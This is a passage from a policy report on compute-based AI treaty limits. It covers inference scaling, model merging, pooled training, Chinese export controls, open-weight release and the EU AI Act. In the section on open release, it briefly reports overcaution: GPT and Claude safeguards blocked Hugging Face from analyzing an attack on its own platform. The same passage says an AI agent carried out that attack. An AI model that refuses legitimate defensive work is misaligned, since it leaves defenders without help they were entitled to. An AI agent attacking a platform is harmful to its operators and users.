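When no program can check the work, the gains from extra computing depend on the model's own judgment. A firm could run a hundred attempts at a software repair and keep one that passes the tests, but if it generated a hundred drafts of a business strategy, someone would have to read them all or trust a verifier to choose. Excluded firms would therefore do best in software, mathematics and other fields where results are easy to test. These are also the fields where benchmark scores most easily overstate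 a model's general ability.

### The joint project can use the same methods

The joint project could use extra inference compute in all the ways an excluded firm could, and with a stronger model. If a method equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute worked equally well for both, a firm with a 10^24 FLOP model would still be a thousandfold behind a project with a 10^27 FLOP model.

In practice, the gains from scaffolds would differ between weaker and stronger models, but the evidence is mixed on which would gain more. Epoch AI found that scaffolds matter more for weaker models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists scores on SWE-bench Verified from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under different scaffolds, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Some of this narrowing may occur because a model that already solves three quarters of the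 tasks has less room to improve. Goemans and colleagues expect simple tools to help strong models less, while complex systems with many steps and tools may help them more. An excluded firm might therefore catch up on routine code repairs but fall further behind on long projects.

The project could also combine any published scaffold with its own secret ones. Governments might give it classified data or access to special equipment, which Goemans and colleagues list as a separate source of ability.

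Extra spending on inference could in theory make up for any difference in training. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a simple model in which halving the training compute and doubling the inference compute leaves performance the same. A firm with a thousandth of the project's training compute would then need 1,000 times as much inference compute for each answer. It would spend 60 cents to match an answer that cost the project 0.06 cents, or $60 to match one that cost the project 6 cents because it used longer reasoning. The model is probably too optimistic over such a large range, because Snell and colleagues found that extra inference compute did not make up for less training on the hardest problems.

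Still, a firm can benefit without matching the project, since extra attempts can take a model from failing at a customer's job to doing it acceptably. Goemans and colleagues similarly argue that improvements at the time of use let more people reach a dangerous level of ability, even if the best systems stay ahead. They are answering a possible objection that the base model remains the main constraint, since most impressive scaffolds have used models at or near the frontier.

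### Why a training limit misses these methods

The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that optimizes an AI's parameters. Voting, search and scaffolds don't change the parameters, so the limit doesn't cover them, just as it doesn't cover prompting. Fine-tuning a verifier or teaching a model to reason does count, but the examples above needed very little such training.

The boundary is less clear when a firm trains a model on its own best answers, which Snell and colleagues suggest as a way to make the gains permanent. Suppose the firm's model has 10 billion active parameters and makes 100 attempts at each of a million problems, using 10,000 tokens per attempt. The attempts take 2 × 10^22 FLOP, while training on one correct attempt per problem takes only 6 × 10^20 FLOP. The project would exceed the draft's 10^22 FLOP threshold for approval if inspectors counted both the attempts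 and the training, but would fall well below it if they counted only the training.

Limits on chips would directly affect inference. The MIRI draft lets monitored data centers run existing models, but inspectors could slow the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than inference does. Separate attempts at a task could still run on separate machines, but a very large model spread over many chips might run worse. The draft also permits limits on annual chip production and requires chips to stay off if inspectors cannot verify how they are being used.

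Memory would be the first obstacle to running the largest models outside monitored facilities. The 16 H100s that the draft leaves uninspected have 1,280 gigabytes in total, while Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1,400 gigabytes even at four bits each. A smaller model would fit, but longer reasoning would reduce the number of people it could serve. Running a model with 10 billion active parameters at a tenth of the speed assumed for training, the 16 chips could produce about 2.8 billion tokens a day. That is enough for 2.8 million ordinary answers of 1,000 tokens, or 14,000 answers that each take 200 times as much computing.

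Scher and colleagues did not propose a general limit on inference. They wrote in 2025 that existing models did not seem able to advance AI research substantially just by running, and that controlling inference would require more invasive measures. *TasteVal* weakens the first claim, since Opus 5.0 got more out of a fixed amount of experimental computing when it reasoned for longer. If regulators became concerned that running models could substantially advance AI research, they could order a closed service to cap the computing it spent on each answer, but they could not change the settings on copies of an open-weight model.

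They could instead watch the cloud companies that rent out chips. Goemans and colleagues consider identity checks on customers, automated scans for dangerous content, and alerts for unusual patterns of computing. But privacy rules and customers' contracts may forbid the scans, and heavy use for a cyberattack may look the same as heavy use for ordinary programming. None of these measures would reach a customer who ran the model on its own chips.

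## Merging separately trained models

Several firms that had each reached the training limit could use model merging, which combines the parameters of separately trained models into one model. Merging can take only minutes of arithmetic and no further training, so a limit on training runs might not apply to it. How much it would help excluded firms depends on how much better the merged model is than the original models.

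### How to combine parameters

Suppose a base model has only two parameters, 2 and 5. One firm trains it on mathematics and ends up with 4 and 5. Another trains it on Japanese and ends up with 2 and 9. The average of the two models is 3 and 7, which keeps half of each firm's change.

To keep more, the firms can add their changes to the base:

merged model = base + λ × (sum of the changes made by fine-tuning).

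With λ = 1, the merged model's parameters are 4 and 9, which keeps both changes. With λ = 0.5, the result is the average again. In real models, different kinds of fine-tuning alter many of the same parameters, and the changes can conflict. If one firm raised a parameter by 2 and the other lowered it by 2, the changes would cancel out. A method called TIES-Merging discards the smallest changes, checks whether the increases or the decreases to each parameter have the larger total, and averages only the changes in that direction.

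This arithmetic works only if a given parameter has the same role in every model. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that a network's internal units can be in any order without affecting what it computes. If one network has units with the values 1 and 9, and another has the same units in the opposite order, the two may behave identically. But their average is 5 and 5, which matches neither. Models fine-tuned from the same base avoid this problem because they keep the base's order. Their parameters can still diverge, and the worst-case damage from averaging two models grows with the square of the distance between them.

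Firms can instead keep their experts separate behind a router, as in a mixture-of-experts model. This preserves more of what each expert learned, but the joined model uses more memory and usually costs more to run.

### Japanese mathematics from three small models

In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, used an automatic search to find ways of merging models. They wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. They started with three 7-billion-parameter models that other developers had fine-tuned from Mistral 7B, one for Japanese and two for mathematics in English.

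An evolutionary algorithm searched for the best settings, such as how much weight to give each parent model. Over 1,000 trials, it built merged models with different settings, scored each on 1,069 translated problems, and tried variations on the most successful ones. The final test used 250 other problems. An answer counted only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

| Model | Parameters | Mathematics in Japanese | General Japanese |
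|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 7 billion | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Mathematics parent (WizardMath) | 7 billion | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Mathematics parent (Abel) | 7 billion | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Best merge with ready-made settings | 7 billion | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Best parent after fine-tuning on the 1,069 problems | 7 billion | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| Merge with evolved settings | 7 billion | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Llama 2-70B | 70 billion | 18.0 | 64.5 |
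| GPT-4 | Undisclosed | 78.8 | Not tested |

The merged model scored 22 points more than its best parent, but the mathematics models were too weak in Japanese for the test, and the Japanese model was poor at mathematics. The settings also mattered a great deal, since another ready-made recipe scored only 4.4.

If each answer took about 300 tokens, the search's 1,000 trials used roughly 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of what the MIRI draft would allow without permission. The developers of the Japanese parent had already trained it on an extra 100 billion tokens of Japanese text. By the standard formula, that took about 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, more than 900 times as much as the search. Merging let Akiba and colleagues use the results of this training without doing it themselves.

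### Larger models and more experts

*What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) examines when merging works, using 384 merges of Google's PaLM 2 models. The models had 1, 8, 24 or 64 billion parameters, both with and without earlier training to follow instructions. The researchers fine-tuned a separate expert model for each of eight kinds of task, including summarizing and judging sentiment, then merged two, four, six or eight experts by four methods.

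Larger models merged better, and so did models already tuned to follow instructions. With 8-billion-parameter models that lacked this tuning, a merge of two specialist models reached 66% of the specialists' performance on their own tasks, but a merge of eight reached only 39%. With the instruction-tuned versions, the figures were 91% and 86%. For the largest instruction-tuned models, all four merging methods gave similar results, so simple averaging was enough.

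Merged models often did worse than each expert model at that expert's own task, but better on kinds of task that no expert had trained on. On those unfamiliar tasks, merges of more than six large instruction-tuned experts outperformed a single model trained on all eight training tasks together. However, the tasks were fairly simple by current standards.

*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the gain from adding experts came from the first few. A tenth firm joining a merger might therefore add little unless it brought a skill the others lacked. With nine experts, the average prediction error was 42% lower for models of 32 billion parameters than for models of half a billion.

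Merging also works on models above 100 billion parameters. *Assembly of Experts* describes how the German company TNG merged two 671-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek's R1 and the March 2025 version of V3, by taking the routed experts from R1 and everything else from V3. The merged model performed about as well as R1 on a combined score for competition mathematics and conversation while using about 40% fewer output tokens. TNG also tried many other mixtures, and none produced a broken model.

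Some companies merge separately trained models in production. *Command A* (2025) describes how teams at Cohere train expert models separately and then merge them into one model for business customers. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) describes a similar merge of experts in reasoning, coding and agent work. Excluded firms could copy these methods, but they would first need to agree on a base model.

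### Experts trained apart on separate data

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) tested a way for organizations to build a model together without sharing their data. The project, led by the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, began with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of public text. Each data owner would receive this model and train an expert on 50 billion tokens of its own data. The researchers simulated the owners with seven collections, including news, code, academic papers and Reddit posts.

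If each owner trained only its own copy, the experts would diverge. Each owner therefore puts two copies of the feed-forward blocks side by side, freezes one copy along with the attention layers, and trains the other. Because each new expert is trained alongside the same frozen public one, the new experts also work fairly well with one another. Each owner trains a short vector that represents its subject, and the router compares each token with these vectors to choose experts.

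A smaller version with three added experts, for mathematics, code and educational text, allowed a comparison with other methods.

| Method | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Simple average of the models' parameters | 39.6 |
| FlexOlmo without the frozen partner | 38.8 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same computing, half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training, twice the computing, all the data | 51.5 |

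Training the experts separately worked slightly better than training them together with the same amount of computing. This is the best evidence in this section that a group of firms could match one firm's larger run. But training the three experts added only 150 billion tokens in total to the base model's trillion, so the experiment provides little evidence about experts that each use as much computing as the base.

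The full version, with all seven added experts, raised the average on 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. It uses 20 billion parameters for each token instead of 7 billion, so each answer takes nearly three times as much computation. An owner can withdraw its data by removing its expert. That could attract hospitals or publishers that would not give their data to an AI company, although a small amount of text may still be recoverable from the weights.

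The institute has since extended the approach to post-training. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) trained experts in mathematics, code, tool use and safety from a 7-billion-parameter model and joined them behind a router. The overall score rose from 31.3 to 49.1, close to the 50.5 from repeating the later stages of training with all the data. The joined model was much weaker in code, at 49.9 against 59.6. Simple averaging scored only 6.5 when the experts had already had long additional training on their subjects. Firms that train heavily on different data would therefore probably need a router to merge their models.

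### Combined skills, but no new ceiling

*Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to give one model skills in five subjects: merging experts trained separately with reinforcement learning, training one model on all five subjects, and distilling the experts into a single model. With a 4-billion-parameter base model, the average scores were 63.7, 62.3 and 63.3 respectively, compared with 57.0 for the base. Merging took minutes once the experts existed, but it lost some skills, including over 40% of the relevant expert's gain on one instruction-following test.

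When Wu and colleagues allowed 32 attempts at each problem in the AIME mathematics competition, none of the merged models did measurably better than the base model. Merging made correct answers more frequent but did not let the models solve any more of the problems. The result covers only small models and one kind of training, but it suggests that the base model largely limits which problems a merged model can solve.

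Distillation can recover some of the performance lost in merging. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) used a merged model as the starting point for distilling six specialists and recovered 97.0% of their average gain, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method. But the final model surpassed only one of the six specialists, and all six had to share an architecture and a starting model.

None of these experiments produced a merged model that far outperformed every expert model in that expert's own subject, or showed that merging can replace a pre-training run ten times larger. An expert model trained on law adds little to the merged model's ability in physics. Ten firms that divided the subjects among them would get a broader model, but its ability in each subject would still come mainly from the shared base model and one firm's training.

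### Training pooled over the internet

Firms could also cooperate during training. In pooled training, each participant starts with a copy of the same model and trains it on a different share of the data for a while. The software then averages the changes, and everyone starts the next round from the result. This amounts to merging the copies thousands of times during one run. Because the copies stay similar, participants can train a base model together and not just add skills to an existing one.

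Slow internet connections are the main obstacle. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), participants exchanged their changes to the model only once every 30 training steps and compressed them more than 146-fold. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the standard formula. Anyone with suitable chips could join, and the software scored each contribution before accepting it. The model got 67.1% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2-70B, which had trained on nearly twice as many tokens. Llama 2 was almost three years old by then, so the result shows that pooling works but not that it produces a competitive model.

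Each participant in that run needed at least eight B200s, which together are faster than the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft would leave uninspected. Smaller runs can use consumer hardware. *Agora* (2026) describes an 8.6-billion-parameter model that 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips, trained on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. That training took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest pooled runs used about a thousandth as much computing as frontier models. The computing used in pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the frontier. If both rates continued, pooled training would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies could gather enough chips this decade. A run across 10,000 sites might also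 need six times as much computing as a run in one place to get the same result.

A limit of 10^24 FLOP is about twice the compute used in the Covenant run, so pooled training could soon reach it. The limit would then be harder to enforce because, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out, a community run may have no central point of control. The MIRI draft would restrict research on pooled training methods for this reason.

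### Ten legal runs or one illegal run

Suppose ten firms start from a shared base model, each trains an expert with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, under the limit of 10^24 FLOP, and they join the experts behind a router. At the H100 price used earlier, each firm would pay about $1.8 million to rent the chips. Whether the firms have broken the law depends on which compute regulators count toward the limit. The table assumes that training the base model also took 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

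| Counting rule | One expert | Joined model |
|---|---|---|
| By run: each training run separately | 9 × 10^23, legal | Ten legal runs |
| By final model: all the expert runs that went into it | 9 × 10^23, legal | 9 × 10^24, illegal |
| By ancestry: the expert runs and the shared base | 1.8 × 10^24, illegal | 9.9 × 10^24, illegal |

Counting by run is the easiest rule to enforce, because inspectors only need to watch the chips. But it requires defining a run. The Covenant participants trained separately for 30 steps at a time, and nobody would call each of those periods a separate run. The ten firms also train separately and combine the results, but only once. A sensible definition would cover any group that plans from the start to combine its work, no matter how rarely its members exchange parameters.

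Counting by final model would close this gap, but it would treat ten narrow experts as one general model trained with ten times the computing. The experiments above suggest the joined model would be weaker than such a model. The rule would therefore forbid some fairly harmless cooperation, such as hospitals combining experts on different diseases. Regulators who cared mainly about preventing very capable models might accept this, since nobody has tested how well large experts combine.

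Counting by ancestry, the strictest rule, would stop firms from evading the limit by training the same model in turn, but it would also prevent a firm from training a base close to the limit any further, even to fix a fault. The MIRI draft partly avoids this with a separate allowance of 10^23 FLOP for older models. If the ten firms' base were one of those models, each expert run would be nine times the allowance. The European Union also has a separate rule for modified models.

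An ancestry rule would have to count shared training only once. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six saved versions from a single training run. Adding up each version's full history would make that run look almost six times its real size. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count distillation teachers as ancestors.

Open weights make both stricter rules hard to enforce. If the ten firms published their experts separately, each firm could comply with the final-model rule, and any user could download the experts and join them. Training a small router would take too little computing for inspectors to notice, and averaging would take almost none. Regulators could prevent this only before publication, when they decide whether to approve the expert runs. Scher and colleagues would require approval for large runs, which would give inspectors a chance to notice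 that ten firms had applied to train from the same base.

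## Chip export controls and the turn to open release in China

Firms can merge published models only as long as somebody keeps publishing them. China provides the closest evidence on whether firms shut out of the frontier would keep publishing. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies since October 2022, and those companies now make most of the leading open-weight models. According to the displacement argument, the restrictions helped cause this, because barring firms from the frontier pushes them into open release. If that is right, a joint project that barred other firms from frontier training would push them to release open-weight models that compete with it.

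### The controls since 2022

The first rules required a license to export a chip to China if it exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. They stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then sold China versions with slower data exchange, the A800 and the H800, and DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department set new limits that did not depend on data exchange speed, which ended those sales too. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, computed much more slowly but had fast memory, so it suited running models better than training them. The US government blocked the H20 in April 2025, reversed that decision in the summer, and in December agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200. In 2026 it acted against purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and the chairman of the House Select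 Committee on China praised it for closing a loophole.

Chips still got past the controls. *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says* (Pearson, 2026) reports that the same committee accused China of using sophisticated smuggling networks. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, Lambert describes Chinese companies' use of chips in countries such as Malaysia as much the same as smuggling, and thinks it had grown massively in the previous six to nine months. Chinese factories also supply more chips than they used to. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a recent LongCat model entirely on Chinese chips.

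Anson Ho of Epoch AI guessed in April 2026 that the overall gap in computing power between American and Chinese companies had not changed much, although the gap in training runs had grown somewhat. The controls therefore held Chinese companies back but did not stop them from training larger models each year.

### Which companies published, and when

Chinese companies under the same controls have made different choices (Epoch AI; Lambert; SiliconANGLE, *Moonshot launches open-source 'Kimi K2 Thinking' AI with a trillion parameters*, 2025).

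| Company | Weights published | Changes of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen models since August 2023 | Kept its best models closed from mid-2024; said in July 2026 that its next large one would be open |
| DeepSeek | Its main models since late 2023 | None |
| Baidu | ERNIE 4.5 in June 2025 | Gave up its commitment to closed models; may have gone back to it with ERNIE 5.0 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2 Thinking in November 2025, K3 in July 2026 | Kept its early models closed |
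| MiniMax | Several models | Made its licenses more restrictive over time |
| Tencent | Hunyuan models | Once barred users in the European Union, Britain and South Korea; now uses the permissive Apache license |

The reasons companies gave had little to do with chips. Baidu announced its move to open release in February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, and cited DeepSeek as a motive. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a July 2024 interview that any lead a company gained by staying closed would be brief, and that DeepSeek lost little by publishing, which helped it attract talented people. He also complained that the embargo on advanced chips hindered DeepSeek's work, but he did not give it as a reason to publish. Lambert thinks Alibaba's small open models succeed by bringing developers to the company's large cloud business.

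The timing fits the displacement argument poorly. Baidu kept its models closed for more than two years under the chip controls and changed course only after a Chinese competitor had succeeded by publishing its models. Alibaba moved toward closed models and then back while the controls remained in force. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, kept its flagship Doubao models closed through 2025. Because the controls applied to all three companies, they cannot explain why the companies chose differently, although they may have made publishing more attractive to each.

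### Staff, chips and second place

The displacement argument assumes that firms shut out of the frontier keep their researchers and chips but cannot win customers by having the best model. It also assumes that these firms are free to publish their models and that doing so brings them users, standing or government favor.

Chinese companies have kept capable teams. Florian Brand, Lambert's co-host, describes groups of two or three hundred researchers, mostly in their mid-20s, all working to make one model very good. These companies have far fewer paying customers than OpenAI or Anthropic, so they can devote a larger share of their chips to training. They have also lost people. Ho notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A joint project with hiring rules like MAGIC's could draw away many more.

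Chinese companies have also mostly trailed American ones in ability, and Tang Jie of Zhipu AI suggested that the gap might be widening. But they stayed close enough for their models to interest customers. A Moonshot engineer told Lambert that it helps to be catching up instead of pushing the frontier, which may be one reason the company's costs are lower.

Alibaba's record suggests that being behind encourages a company to publish its models. Alibaba gave away most of its models and kept the best ones, which had some chance of winning paying customers. By the same logic, a company that catches up has a reason to stop publishing. A firm under a fixed training limit would be unlikely to catch up with an advancing project, but it might have nothing better to sell than the model it was thinking of giving away.

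### What a company gains by publishing

Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, it stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. It still planned to publish the model's weights within days. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, explained in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that once the weights are public, other companies can run the model on chips they have already bought. Chan thinks the chip shortage makes publishing more attractive to Chinese developers but does not fully explain why they do it.

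A simple model of a developer's sales shows why the shortage matters:

daily sales = price × the smaller of (serving capacity, customer demand).

Suppose a developer can serve 1 trillion tokens a day but customers want 3 trillion. If it publishes the weights and half the demand moves to other hosts, the remaining 1.5 trillion still exceeds its capacity, so it sells as much as before, provided the price holds. A developer with enough chips to serve all 3 trillion would lose half its sales.

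Prices for Kimi K3 held at first. On July 27, Willison (2026) found seven providers already offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at the same $3 per million input tokens. Moonshot's license may have helped keep prices steady, because a company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use K3 commercially.

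This reason to publish would disappear under a treaty that limited only training. An excluded firm could buy as many chips as it needed to serve its own customers, so it would lose sales by letting others host the model. The reason would remain if the treaty also made chips scarce.

Open release has brought Chinese companies users. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China reported on a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help Airbnb with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. A Qwen model also summarizes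 about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. The News reports that the chief executive of Germany's Siemens saw "no disadvantages" in using Chinese open models to train the company's specialized ones.

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything, so the developers gained only a reputation and perhaps future customers.

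The committees' chairmen, both Republicans, compare the trend to the spread of cheap network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing entrenched Chinese models would take years and cost taxpayers billions. DoorDash gave a milder estimate, that replacing one model built into a larger system would take six months. Customers also depend on the developer mainly for later versions, since nobody can withdraw published weights. The chairmen's claim that the models are hard to trace is better supported, because anyone can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into another product.

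The models help both attackers and defenders. The committees cite public reports that someone used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean financial institutions in the fall of 2026. Brand recounts that when an AI agent attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, safeguards on GPT and Claude blocked the company from using those models to analyze the attack, so it used the Chinese model GLM instead.

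Chinese developers also gain standing with their government. The State Council, China's cabinet, has ordered the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence." The committees found that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing help leading developers sustain heavy losses. Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) promoted Kimi K3 the same week. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's bid to lead AI governance would make little progress without popular models of this kind. Excluded firms could expect such favor mainly from governments outside the joint project.

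### Permission to publish

The American controls have not stopped Chinese companies from publishing model weights. A January 2025 rule would have restricted sales of the weights of advanced models developed with American chips, even by foreign companies. It exempted open models because officials thought they did more economic and social good than harm, according to Caixin Global (2025). The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

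China's own government may become the greater obstacle. In July 2026, the month of Xi's speech, officials discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports both those talks and the export controls that China proposed on October 16. The draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI.

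Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters. China would also ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. The ban would also cover models of any size trained on what China classes as core national data, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an explainer from an account linked to the state broadcaster.

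The draft restricts open release much less than private transfers. It does not cover technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry promises automatic licenses for new open releases, which it would grant almost as soon as a company applied. A company could sell foreign customers access to a restricted model through a website or app without a license, but would need one to install the model on servers abroad.

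The draft would not cover Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, because Moonshot had already published it. A new model of the same size would need a license before release, but the license would be automatic. The exemption for published models gives companies another reason to publish, because the state has less control over technology once it is public. However, the government could later start refusing these licenses.

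Until the final rules take effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Under *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, they must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. These requirements suit a private contract better than a file that anyone can download for free, but they have not been much of an obstacle so far. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reports that both companies cleared the process within about ten days.

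### Other explanations

Foreign distrust gives Chinese companies a reason to publish model weights that is unrelated to chips. The Select Committee on China concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek's website and app funneled Americans' private data to foreign intelligence, according to CyberScoop. A customer who believes this can still run the published weights on servers in its own country. Airbnb keeps its Qwen models on American servers, and the two House committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk to user data. A Chinese company that kept its weights private could not reach such customers. An excluded firm in Canada or France would have less need to publish for this reason, because more customers would trust it to host the model.

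National policy is a second possible cause. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers wanted to put AI to use rather than pursue AGI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) also describes a Chinese focus on manufacturing productivity and on models tailored to particular industries. Cheap models that factories can adapt serve those goals well. Still, Alibaba and DeepSeek were releasing open models by 2023, so the recent official enthusiasm cannot have started the practice.

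Imitation fits the timing of the turn to open release best. Suppose a closed model earns its developer $100 million a year while no comparable open model exists, and $20 million a year once a rival publishes one. If publishing its own model would bring the developer $40 million a year in other benefits, it will stay closed until the rival publishes and then follow. Baidu's switch to open release after DeepSeek published R1 seems to fit this pattern. A single strong release could therefore lead many excluded firms to publish, though they might all stay closed if nobody went first.

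Developers outside China also publish when they are behind. Export controls do not prevent the American start-ups Thinking Machines, Poolside and Arcee from buying chips, but all three have released weights. This supports part of the displacement argument, since firms that trail have less to lose by publishing, whatever put them behind. China might therefore have produced many open-weight models even without the chip controls. Lambert counts only seven or eight significant Chinese developers, too few to separate the causes. Scarce chips most likely left companies with less to lose by publishing, which they already had other reasons to do.

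### What excluded firms might do instead

A firm barred from frontier training would not have to make general-purpose models. Under Forethought's plan, the most capable companies could work for the joint project as contractors, which would tend to leave weaker firms to publish rival models.

Other firms could build applications on models trained by others, as Anysphere did with Chinese open-weight models. Such a firm benefits from open weights without adding to the supply and has little reason to publish its own improvements.

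Specialized models are another possibility. Several companies that build AI agents have told Lambert that they want small, fast models that do one repetitive task very well, and Lambert thinks most existing models for fields such as mathematics and biology are not specialized enough. A training limit would hardly affect this business. A developer might keep a specialized model private, but it can also have a commercial reason to publish one. Thinking Machines, for example, sells a fine-tuning service, so publishing a model that is easy to adapt brings it customers.

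Few large Chinese developers have clearly given up on general-purpose models. Lambert thought MiniMax might have stopped chasing the frontier, but Brand disagreed and expected a much larger model from it by the end of 2026. These companies could still hope to catch up. If a treaty took away that hope, more firms would probably turn to contracts, applications or specialized work.

### How a treaty would differ

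A chip shortage slows a training run but does not prevent it. DeepSeek could have reached 10^25 FLOP by running V3's chips for five and a half months instead of 54 days. A treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP would have outlawed even V3, however long it took to train. The treaty might also leave excluded firms with plenty of chips for serving customers, whereas Chinese developers have not had enough for this.

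The American controls apply mainly to China, whose government wants its companies to succeed. A joint project would exclude firms in many countries, including its member countries. It might also withhold its research and best models from those firms, whereas Chinese developers could learn from American research and models.

Chinese developers also got around the controls with smuggled chips, rented chips and foreign data centers, which helped them train larger models than American officials intended. A treaty with direct inspections of data centers, like the MIRI draft, might leave fewer ways around its limits. Excluded firms would therefore probably do worse under a strictly enforced agreement than Chinese firms have done under the export controls, and better under an agreement that nobody enforced.

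The US government could limit what Chinese companies bought, but not what they published at home. Governments that signed a treaty restricting training could control what every firm in their own countries published, and they could use the same treaty to limit open release.

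## Limiting open release by training compute: the European Union's rule

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, allows open-weight models of any size, but training compute affects what developers must do before and after publishing them. Above 10^25 FLOP, open-source developers lose their exemptions and take on duties that are hard to carry out once anyone can download the weights. The Act is the closest existing law to a compute-based cap, a limit on publishing weights that depends on training compute.

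### The line at 10^25 FLOP

The Act covers general-purpose models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, usually counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. The Act adds duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists examples including biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Training with 10^25 FLOP costs about $20.5 million at the H100 price used earlier.

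According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can contest this presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. That level changes over time, so a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could escape the extra duties if it were far enough behind the frontier. Promising good safeguards would not be enough. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties if its abilities or impact are comparable.

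The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has exceeded the compute threshold or will exceed it. Because developers plan their computing in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate a model's total training compute before pre-training starts.

### What open-source developers are spared

The developer of an open-source model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. A developer outside the EU also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. Both must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

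To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its design and use, and the license must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. The Commission rules out licenses that require large users to obtain separate permission, or that are free for some users and paid for others. Several well-known open-weight models are released under such terms.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Restriction in the license | Open-source relief |
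|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | None | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10^24 | None | Yes |
| Muse Glimmer | Below 10^25 unless Meta used over 55 trillion tokens | None | Probably |
| Muse Spark Open | About 10^25 if Meta used 40 trillion tokens | Limited commercial terms | Probably not |
| Kimi K3 | Nearly 2 × 10^25, a guess | Larger companies selling access need a separate agreement | No |
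| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need permission | No |

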